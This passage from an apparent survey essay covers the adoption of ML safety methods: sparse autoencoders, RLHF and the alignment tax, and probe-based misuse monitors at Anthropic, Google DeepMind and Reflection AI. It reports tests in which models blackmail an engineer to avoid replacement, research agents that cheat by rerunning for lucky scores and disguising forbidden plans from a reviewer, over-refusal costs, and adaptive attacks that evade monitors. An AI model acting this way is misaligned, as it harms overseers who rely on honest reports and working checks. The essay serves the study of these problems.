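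In the good dictionary, with k = 4, all 22 features counted as recovered, but the matching entries for 2 of them (9 percent) never became active. In the bad one, with k = 13, this happened for 3 of 18 recovered features (17 percent). The abstract's figure of up to 77 percent comes from an earlier run and includes many entries too far from their features to count as recovered.

Both failures in the good dictionary occurred because the artificial network had stored pairs of features as opposite directions, and one dictionary entry matched both members of a pair. Since values in z cannot be negative, the entry responded to one feature and stayed at zero for the other. Better training would not fix this, and an L1 dictionary has the same restriction. When Bal repeated the audit with a Windows version of the same software, the bad dictionary had a fourth failure. TopK itself caused this one, because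 other entries repeatedly had larger values and filled the top k.

### Published dictionaries and users' reasons

Published collections of dictionaries use different types. OpenAI released TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, while Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a large collection for the Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU. In *How LLMs Learn* (2025), Inaba, Inui and colleagues published TopK dictionaries for a bilingual Japanese-English model at six stages of its training. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024), a collection made for comparing methods, includes seven types, among them L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka BatchTopK.

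The label on a published dictionary also may not show how its developers trained it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that BatchTopK dictionaries use the JumpReLU function with a single threshold after training. Someone who downloads one may therefore see JumpReLU in the code, even though its developers trained it with BatchTopK and didn't have to tune a penalty.

Jacquier and colleagues call TopK "now-standard", and recent research papers give some support for this if the term includes BatchTopK. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for every dictionary. Several papers also give reasons for their choice, which is more direct evidence than adoption alone:

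| Work | Method | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) | TopK | more precise control of sparsity |
| *BehaviorBox* (2025) | BatchTopK | sets the average L0 directly instead of through an L1 penalty |
| Inaba and colleagues | TopK | easier to train, with better reconstruction |
| *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) | BatchTopK | no L1 coefficient to tune |

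All four reasons concern control or ease of training, and only Inaba and colleagues also mention performance. Four papers are not a representative sample, and researchers may take better performance for granted when they cite the OpenAI results. Still, researchers who use a dictionary to study something else seem to care a lot about avoiding a hyperparameter search.

BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally at the same L0, so the choice between them is better evidence that convenience matters than the move away from L1 is. Small research teams that choose BatchTopK avoid tuning a penalty, while Google DeepMind had the resources to train many JumpReLU dictionaries and keep the ones with a suitable L0. But DeepMind's researchers had also developed JumpReLU, and they released Gemma Scope in 2024, before BatchTopK appeared, so they were not choosing between the two.

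## 2016 to 2026: safety methods applied in training

Safety training methods are harder to compare than sparse dictionaries, which researchers could test on artificial models whose true features they knew. Nobody can list every situation in which a language model might do harm, so researchers can't test a safety method against all of them. Developers still have to choose a method, and since about 2016 researchers have proposed many more than developers have used.

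### Methods in use and methods left in papers

RLHF started as safety research. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on people's choices between pairs of short video clips, because many goals are easier to recognize than to write as a formula. In 2022 Anthropic replaced some of the human choices with a constitution, a written list of principles for the model to follow. The model criticizes and rewrites its own responses using the principles, and an AI system picks the better of two responses. Refusal training adds examples in which the model turns down harmful requests.

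Debate and recursive reward modelling date from 2018 and address tasks that people can't judge without help. In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a person picks the winner, in the hope that a bad argument is easier to spot than a bad answer. In recursive reward modelling, people train assistants with RLHF, use them to help evaluate harder work, and train the next model on those evaluations.

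Certified robustness gives a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input cannot change a model's output. In a version for image classifiers that Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, the computer adds random noise to many copies of an image and lets the classifier vote. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and the winning class gets a share p of all possible noisy copies, no change smaller than this radius can alter the result:

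radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so p = 0.99 gives 2.33. The user has to estimate p from a sample. With σ = 0.5 and 99.9 percent confidence, the guaranteed radius is 0.75 if the model gives the same answer on all 100 copies, and 1.23 if it does so on all 1,000. The guarantee therefore multiplies the computation needed for every answer. It also works poorly for language, because someone can reword a harmful request completely without changing its meaning.

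| Method | People | Computing and changes to training | Settings it adds | Released models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | labellers who compare responses | a reward model and reinforcement learning | drift penalty, clipping range and others | ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat |
| Written constitution | authors of the principles | the model rewrites and compares responses | mix of data | Claude |
| Refusal training | people who write or check examples | more examples in the existing training | share of refusals | Llama 2-Chat, Claude |
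| Debate | judges who follow whole arguments | two debaters and several turns per question | number and length of turns | no apparent report |
| Recursive reward modelling | evaluators who work with AI assistants | a round of RLHF for each assistant | number of rounds, division of tasks | no apparent report |
| Certified robustness | none | many evaluations per answer | noise level, number of copies | no apparent report for language models |

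In 2024, OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to point out errors in code for the people who rate responses, which was a step towards recursive reward modelling. The leading companies publish little about their training, so they may have used more of these methods than they report.

Constitutions and refusal training mostly change the data, so a company that already runs RLHF can add them easily. RLHF was never convenient, because it required a new workforce and a training procedure that was hard to get right, but developers adopted it anyway.

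### The alignment tax

Safety researchers call what developers lose by using a safer method the alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, a developer loses nothing by making a system safe, so has no reason to release an unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe eliminates all its performance. The EA Forum's entry on the term credits Christiano with distinguishing between reducing the tax and getting developers to accept it through persuasion or coordination.

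Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written soon after ChatGPT came out:

- The performance tax is what the model loses in ability.
- The development tax is the money, computing and staff time that the method takes.
- The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between a pretrained model and one that is safe enough to release.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) measures the performance tax with general benchmarks:

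alignment tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

Leike preferred to measure the loss by the extra computing needed to make up for it. If the safer model matches the original only by writing two responses and keeping the better one, it needs twice the computing, which is a tax of 100 percent. Leike put the tax at 40 percent if a tenth of tasks need four responses, but only three of the four are extra, so the same method gives 30 percent.

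Benchmarks can miss part of the loss because few of them test whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) therefore defines a safety cost as the usefulness a model loses on harmless requests. It compares models with and without safety training in each language, so that a model's general weakness in a language does not count toward the safety cost. A company that tests only in English could underestimate the loss for users of other languages.

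Leike guessed that the development tax for InstructGPT, OpenAI's first model trained with RLHF to follow instructions, was roughly 5 to 20 percent of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model it started from. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size, so it matters less for larger models. The whole procedure took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time Leike wrote, the team could reuse code and data to produce a fairly good model within three months. This is an example of increasing returns in Arthur's sense, because RLHF became faster to apply as developers used it. Debate was never used enough to improve in the same way.

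### Inconvenience apart from indifference

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) states that developers are more likely to implement a safety technique if it is simple to add and reduces general capability only slightly. Its own technique adds synthetic data to the pretraining data and needs no new algorithm or network design. The claim about developers is advice to inventors, and nobody has tested it by measuring adoption rates.

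In online discussions, safety researchers have distinguished three reasons why a company might ignore a good safety method. The company might not care, the method might produce models that cannot compete, or the method might be inconvenient. Inconvenience alone could deter a company that cares, even if the method is competitive. In one hypothetical example, safe models require training code in Haskell, a programming language that makes bugs less likely. Machine learning is not fundamentally harder in Haskell, but the libraries are in Python, and few companies would want to rewrite them. Working with human labellers is also inconvenient, and so is having an independent team of testers whose objections managers must take seriously. On this view, a company adopts a method when pressure from its leaders and employees outweighs the inconvenience.

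Most of the support for this view comes from other fields. The language researchers, for example, used Python despite disliking it. In computer security, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that developers bypass an approved procedure when it is harder than the unapproved one. It also attributes the slow spread of email authentication to a split between those who paid for it and those who benefited. Safety training has a similar split, since the company pays for it but much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers.

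Leike gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose cautious restrictions at release blocked some legitimate uses. Two competitors with fewer restrictions, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, became more popular. Leike warns that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways. The example also concerns a performance tax, not inconvenience for the developer.

Some researchers conclude that safety work should concentrate on measures that are easy to adopt, because companies will adopt little else. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) reports Ryan Greenblatt's argument about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Greenblatt gave leading companies less than a 20 percent chance of producing safety cases that justify high confidence, and thought they were unlikely to pause if they failed to do so.

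A preference for methods with a low alignment tax (little extra effort or lost performance) could be dangerous if those methods all have the same weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares methods by the circumstances in which each would fail. It finds that RLHF, RLAIF (the version with AI feedback) and weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, have a low tax and share almost all their failure modes. Iterated amplification, which has many copies of a model work together as a supervisor, avoids these failures but has a high tax, and debate falls in between.

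Suppose three methods each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 cases. If they always coincide, all three fail together once in 10 cases, and the second and third methods add no protection. The paper's classification is based on argument, not experiments, but it identifies a harm that a bad choice of optimizer does not cause. A company that added several convenient safety methods could believe it had several layers of protection when it had only one.

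### Whether RLHF paid for itself

The usual reply is that a safety method can have a negative tax, meaning that it makes the model better. According to Leike, people on average preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples to follow. The smaller model was more useful because it had been trained to do what users asked. InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on some question-answering and translation benchmarks, but OpenAI mostly corrected this by mixing some of the original training data back in.

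These results suggest that RLHF spread because it improved the product. If so, its success is weak evidence that companies will adopt a method whose only benefit is safety. The comparison with GPT-3 also combines two changes, since the same training taught the model to answer requests and to avoid harmful answers. To measure the tax from safety training alone, a developer would have to compare a model trained only to be helpful with one trained to be both helpful and harmless. Leike notes that the preference for InstructGPT does not account for content restrictions, which may impose their own tax.

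In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defended the early work on RLHF. A commenter on the post doubted that ChatGPT depended on that work, arguing that John Schulman, who led the ChatGPT team and specialized in reinforcement learning, would have done the same "or something else equally good" without it. The commenter thought RLHF would probably have spread unless cruder methods had worked just as well. Developers accepted RLHF even though it was burdensome because they could see the gain, as they did with Muon.

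Refusal training is harder to explain as a product improvement, because it makes a model less useful to some customers. Companies use it anyway, presumably because a chatbot that gives out instructions for weapons would bring them scandals and lawsuits. So they do accept a less useful model when the pressure is strong enough and outsiders can easily see the harm. Refusal training also requires little beyond extra data, which probably makes companies more willing to use it.

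Open-source libraries reduce development work for everyone. With Hugging Face's TRL, for example, a small team can use RLHF without building the procedure itself, which took OpenAI nine months. But the library works equally well for a team that wants only a more helpful model. Code alone is also not enough to make a method standard. Iterated amplification did not become standard even after the research organization Ought published a library for breaking questions into smaller ones, the idea behind the method.

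### Good test scores and poor generalization

Developers notice a bad optimizer within hours because the loss is higher than it should be. But a bad safety method may score very well on every test they have and still fail in a situation none of them thought of. A company that replaced RLHF with debate might see no difference for years. Convenience should therefore influence the choice of safety methods more than the choice of optimizers, as with sparse dictionaries. This is an inference from the history of optimizers, but a recent case at Anthropic lets us check part of it.

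In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in tests with fictional scenarios. In the best-known test, an AI agent reads in a company's emails that it will soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, blackmailed the engineer over the affair. In the other tests, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

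The obvious remedy was to train on similar scenarios. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, and the researchers kept only responses in which the model resisted the temptation. They then tried responses that also explained the ethical reasons for resisting. Finally, they used a different kind of data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour, average of three tests |
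|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on advice and training on the largest set of similar scenarios did equally well on these tests. In a separate automated audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice did best overall, while training on the test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes the remaining problems harder to detect without removing many of them.

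The released models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had some of this test-like training. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 models. Those models had other improvements too, so this choice alone does not explain the difference. Still, an easy safety fix earned a nearly perfect score and went into a product while leaving much of the problem in place, which documents a pattern that was only inferred above.

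The better method used only about 1/28 as many tokens as the largest set of scenarios. The effort went into quality. Claude drafted each dilemma, revised it, answered it, and rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without that last rewrite, misbehaviour rose from about 1 to 19 percent. The researchers most needed a test unlike the training data, because without one they could not have known which convenient method to keep.

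Kutasov and colleagues also trained on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. In one experiment this reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although none of the stories was about blackmail. In further tests the benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic has applied methods from this work to every production model since Opus 4.5, and in July 2026 it committed to keeping the public constitution in line with the version most recently used in training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that training on documents about a model's specification can change what the model learns from later training. Two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values because they had first been trained on different specifications.

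All of this fits easily into existing training because it only adds text. Also for convenience, the team used ordinary training on examples instead of reinforcement learning in most of the experiments with scenarios and advice. It was easier to repeat with variations, although the team reports similar effects with both.

Google DeepMind researchers found that another easy remedy, deleting the training examples that show a bad habit, often works less well than expected. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits of Gemini, including blackmail in the same fictional test and confusion about the date. For these two traits, they found small sets of prompts that they could delete without effect. When they kept the prompts but had a different model write the responses, the trait disappeared. The habit had apparently come from the model that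 wrote the original examples, in a form that the filter could not recognize.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a less hopeful view from Anthropic, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement with no measured rate, whereas Kutasov and colleagues ran controlled experiments, mostly on older and smaller models. Both can be right if some training data generalizes much better than most. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why their best methods work, so another developer can't be sure of copying the part responsible.

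### Automated search for safety methods

AI agents could take over the tedious search for safety methods, as they could for optimizer settings. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested this on ten kinds of failure that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). The study grew out of an earlier experiment, described in Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), in which Claude looked for ways to supervise strong models with weak ones.

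For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, wrote it up, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. It then received scores on three to five benchmarks, shared them with the other agents and tried again. The agents could not see the test questions or copy responses from a stronger model. Each benchmark counted by how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

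share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

The total was the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 5 percent on a third scores 34 percent, compared with an ordinary average of 62 percent.

For each failure, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimized a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalize, which agrees with Anthropic's experience of training on one kind of scenario.

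Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents found something better for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best result came from roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for 6.4 hours cost about $128, plus the cost of chips. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

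The winning methods made models worse at following instructions, an example of an "alignment tax", and the study's safeguard was too coarse to catch it. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. But the instruction-following test had only 200 prompts, so a method could lose up to about 11 points and still pass. Scores on that test fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chance could explain any one of these drops but almost certainly not all ten.

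Automation can make unusual methods practical to try, but the agents mostly kept to popular ones unless told to find something new. They proposed 1,601 methods in total, but for sycophancy 98 percent followed the same earlier paper, and for power seeking 95 percent used preference training, mostly DPO. The agents had read the literature and started from what was popular there, much as people do. When Chen and colleagues required novelty, the new methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In separate audits with Petri, an open-source tool that stages conversations to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method was much better for power seeking and worse for sycophancy.

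In a more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its safety training. The best set had about 2,400 examples and raised the model's safety score in Petri to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. By comparison, Meta used more than 1.4 million human judgements for Llama 2-Chat. But Sonnet 5 chose its data using the same kind of Petri audit that produced the final score, and nobody checked whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning. The result could therefore overstate the gain, as the blackmail test did for Sonnet 4.5.

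A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance, and in 8 it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. No winning method depended on cheating, though Chen and colleagues expect that agents with a stronger drive for high scores could do more damage.

All ten failures had benchmarks, and each attempt took half an hour on one chip. Agents can search through training data and loss functions very quickly under these conditions. Debate and recursive reward modelling are meant for work that people cannot score reliably, and Chen and colleagues deliberately left such work out. Fast search may therefore give developers more methods of the kind that already fit into training, but do much less for the methods they have passed over.

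## 2023 to 2026: safety monitors for deployed models

Safety training does not stop every harmful answer, so developers also watch how people use a model after release. A misuse monitor checks for requests or answers that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, and it can block the answer or alert a person. A developer can add a monitor without retraining the model but has to pay to run it on every request, so running costs matter more for monitors than they did for training methods.

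### Text monitors and probes

A text monitor is a second language model that reads the conversation and judges whether it is harmful. An early public example is Llama Guard, which Hakan Inan and colleagues at Meta released in 2023. The simplest kind is easy to set up and adjust, because the developer describes the forbidden uses in a prompt and can change the policy by editing that prompt. But the second model has to process the whole conversation again, which can double the compute a request needs if the two models are the same size.

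A probe is a small classifier that uses activations the deployed model has already computed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Researchers first used probes to study what networks represent, and later adapted them to detect unsafe behaviour.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much less computation a linear probe needs than a separate language model. A probe on all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 activations per layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, calculations per token. A separate model with 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

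Probes are less convenient to set up than text monitors because they need labelled examples and access to the model's activations, and developers have to train a new one for each model and each policy. That work is worthwhile for a company with millions of requests, but a text monitor suits a company with few.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained text monitors on synthetic conversations generated from written rules about what a model may help with. One classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the answer while the model was writing it. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent, but raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and made the model refuse another 0.38 percent of harmless requests. Cunningham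 and colleagues write that these drawbacks limited the system's use in practice, which is more direct evidence than most that inconvenience can limit the adoption of an effective safety method.

They began the next version by improving detection, at a higher cost. A single "exchange classifier" judged each answer together with its prompt, and testers found fewer than half as many serious failures per query. It also used 50 percent more computing than the old design. They then built a cascade, in which a small language model screened everything and passed suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the final version, a linear probe replaced the small model:

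| System | Computing, relative to the old design | Serious failures per million test queries | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then larger model | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger model | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Most of the last reduction in computing came from no longer running a language model on every exchange. If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of computing, running the small model takes about a third of a unit. The small model passes on 10 percent of exchanges to the larger classifier, so the first cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The probe uses almost no computing and passes on 5.5 percent, so the second cascade uses about 0.055 units, an eighth as much. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1 percent of the computing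 for Claude Opus 4.

The probe had to score answers while the model was still writing them, although each training label covered a whole exchange. Ordinary training would penalize the probe for giving a low score to the harmless opening of an exchange that later turned harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted each token's loss by its score z:

weight = exp(z) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

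If three tokens score −4, −4 and 2, the last gets 99.5 percent of the weight, so the low scores before it hardly count. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting puts most of the weight on the token most likely to cause a false alarm. The researchers also averaged scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token could not trigger an alert.

When the probe sends an exchange to the classifier, the system combines their scores. The two tended to make different mistakes, and together they detected more than either did alone or than two language models did together. The probe therefore improved accuracy as well as reducing cost.

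The evidence that the new system uses less compute is stronger than the evidence for its other gains. Refusals fell from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but Cunningham and colleagues measured only 0.073 percent for their own version of the old design, so much of the fall may come from different thresholds or traffic. The testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries to the old design and one in 198,000 queries to the final system. At the old rate, they would have expected 3.7 failures in 198,000 queries, with about a 12 percent chance of finding no more than one.

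### Google DeepMind's probes and long prompts

Also in January 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues) described probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and check only the user's side of the conversation. The researchers trained most of them on 3,175 examples, nearly all short, and tested them on nine kinds of prompt. Some of the test prompts contained whole code repositories, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

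Existing designs failed on the long prompts. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99 percent of long attacks. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88 percent. Averaging works poorly when only a few tokens matter. If ten tokens score +5 and the rest score −1, the average is +2 in a prompt of 20 tokens but almost exactly −1 in a prompt of a million.

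The first new design, MultiMax, takes the highest score instead of the average. That solves the dilution problem, but a longer prompt has more harmless tokens that might score high by chance. One version of MultiMax flagged 82 percent of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise that calculates a weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. It tried about 2,500 designs and produced one similar to MultiMax.

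| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Adaptive attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe (highest window) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 4.8% | 1.7% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
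| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 33.9% | 2.21% |

The weighted error combines all nine tests and counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as much as a missed attack. By this measure, the selected probe ranks between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite, and it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model. The margins of error are wide, so the exact order is uncertain.

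The probes took little compute to train, which also made them easy to tune. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the version that did best on validation data. Choosing the best run lowered the weighted error by a median of only 0.3 percentage points compared with a typical run, while switching from the averaged linear probe to the best design lowered it by about 4 points.

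The researchers left long prompts out of the training data because activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in their chips' memory, and training on them cost 22 times as much. When they did train an attention probe on long prompts, its error was slightly lower than the selected probe's. Training on the more convenient short prompts therefore sacrificed little accuracy, but only because the researchers tested on long prompts and redesigned the probe. On short attacks, the old attention probe missed 10.0 percent and the selected one 8.6 percent, so a team that tested only short prompts would have had little warning that the old probe failed on long ones.

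The new designs helped much less against adaptive attacks, in which another language model rewrites a request to get past the monitor. The selected probe missed 42.5 percent of these, almost the same share as the old attention probe. AlphaEvolve's probe missed fewer, but Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks. The work made monitoring take little computation and fixed a failure researchers could reproduce, but people trying to avoid detection remained a problem.

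### The cost of a cascade

A probe is most reliable when its score is very high or very low. Google DeepMind's cascade therefore uses two thresholds:

- below the lower threshold, the system treats the request as harmless
- above the upper threshold, it treats the request as harmful
- between them, it asks a language model

An algorithm finds the best pair of thresholds from validation data, so nobody has to search for them by hand. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade called the language model on about 8 percent of requests and had a lower error than either monitor alone, though the margins of error were again wide.

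Suppose that one check by the language model costs 1 unit and one check by the probe costs 0.0001. For a million requests of similar length, the costs are:

| Monitor | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Language model on every request | 1,000,000 |
| Probe on every request | 100 |
| Probe, then language model on 8% | 80,100 |
| Probe, then language model on 3% | 30,100 |

At 8 percent, the cascade costs about a twelfth as much as the language model alone but 800 times as much as the probe alone. The last row uses the share given in an appendix to the paper, about 3 percent. According to the introduction, one cascade costs roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash. In every case, nearly all the cost comes from the few requests that the probe can't settle, so a better probe saves money mainly by settling more requests.

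*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use cascades that start with a probe. Both could have afforded to run a text monitor on everything, but at their scale even a modest overhead is expensive. Google DeepMind may also have been following Anthropic's example, since its paper builds on Anthropic's earlier work on cheap monitors.

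### Reflection AI's probe

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues at the AI developer Reflection AI identify three obstacles to wider adoption of probes and try to remove them. Probes used alone tend to be less accurate than language models, they often can't identify which part of a conversation is harmful, and they are hard to build into the software that runs a model.

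Their probe has about 350,000 weights and keeps a running summary of the session, so each token's score also depends on earlier messages. They trained it on more than a million labelled chunks from sessions in which an AI agent used tools. A chunk is a stretch of text that contains one request, action or explanation. They set the threshold so that the probe would flag at most 5 percent of harmless validation sessions, and did the same for a text monitor based on the language model Kimi K3:

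| Result | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe was much better than Kimi K3 at locating harm within a session, but the two were nearly equal at recognizing that a session contained harm somewhere. Kimi K3 also interrupted far fewer ordinary coding sessions, although it judged those as a whole. The comparison of chunks gave the probe an advantage because its training labels came from the same slow, many-step language model procedure as the test labels. Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt at each chunk.

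Labelling every chunk takes more work than labelling each session once, and it helped only with locating harmful requests. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a probe trained on chunk labels scored 0.900 at that task, compared with 0.641 for the same design trained on session labels. Session labels were slightly better for recognizing harmful sessions, at 0.958 against 0.947. They are good enough for a company that reviews suspicious sessions later, but not for one that wants to interrupt a harmful answer and let the rest of the session continue.

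Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an outside testing agent had recorded against their model. The share of attempts that succeeded without an alert fell from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. The agent had received no feedback from the probe, so this result does not show how well the probe would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the model's output by only 0.6 percent. But the model ran on four chips and the probe on a fifth, so output per chip fell by about 20 percent. When the probe shared one of the four chips, output fell by 4.8 percent and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, even though the probe needs few calculations per token.

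The third obstacle resembles the one that Muon's early users faced. Large developers built their own software for running probes, and the interpretability company Goodfire described a similar system for Kimi K3 in October 2026 but did not release it openly. Alfano and colleagues published instructions for adding their probe to SGLang and vLLM, two common programs for running language models. If inconvenience limits adoption, smaller developers should start using probes once software for running them is openly available, even if the probes become no more accurate.

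### Probes against sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders would make better monitors than plain probes. If a dictionary entry stands for a single concept, a classifier built on a few relevant entries should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 datasets. The researchers simulated a practitioner who tries several kinds of classifier and keeps the one that does best on validation data, then checked whether adding sparse autoencoders to the options improved the final result. With plenty of data, the practitioner chose a sparse autoencoder for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Sparse autoencoders also gave no consistent advantage with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, where the researchers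 had expected them to help.

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the methods on harmful requests, including kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data. Linear probes were nearly perfect. A classifier based on one dictionary entry could not fit even the training data, and one based on about 20 entries did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Training the dictionaries further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests the dictionary had discarded relevant information.

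Partly because of these results, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025. Smith and colleagues thought the field had probably invested too much in the method, but they planned to keep using it to debug datasets. It had helped them notice formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, which a classifier could have used as a shortcut.

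Two other results favour sparse autoencoders, so the best method may depend on the task. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, found that they beat probes on raw activations when little computing power is available at run time. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a system that detects personal data for the Japanese company Rakuten. Goodfire trained the classifiers on synthetic examples, and those based on sparse autoencoders generalised to real data much better than the others. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result, but the system is in commercial use.

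For harmful requests, the simpler method also performed better, so convenience and merit both favor it. The earlier enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders may owe more to convenience, since researchers could easily measure and improve reconstruction loss. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the team that ran the 113-dataset comparison, expresses the same doubts about reconstruction loss that Karvonen and colleagues' results had raised. TopK had made dictionaries easier to train, but it had not made them good monitors.

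### The alert threshold

Every monitor needs a threshold, the score at which it refuses a request or raises an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also annoys more innocent users. The threshold is an unusually convenient safety setting because a company can change it in a moment without training anything.

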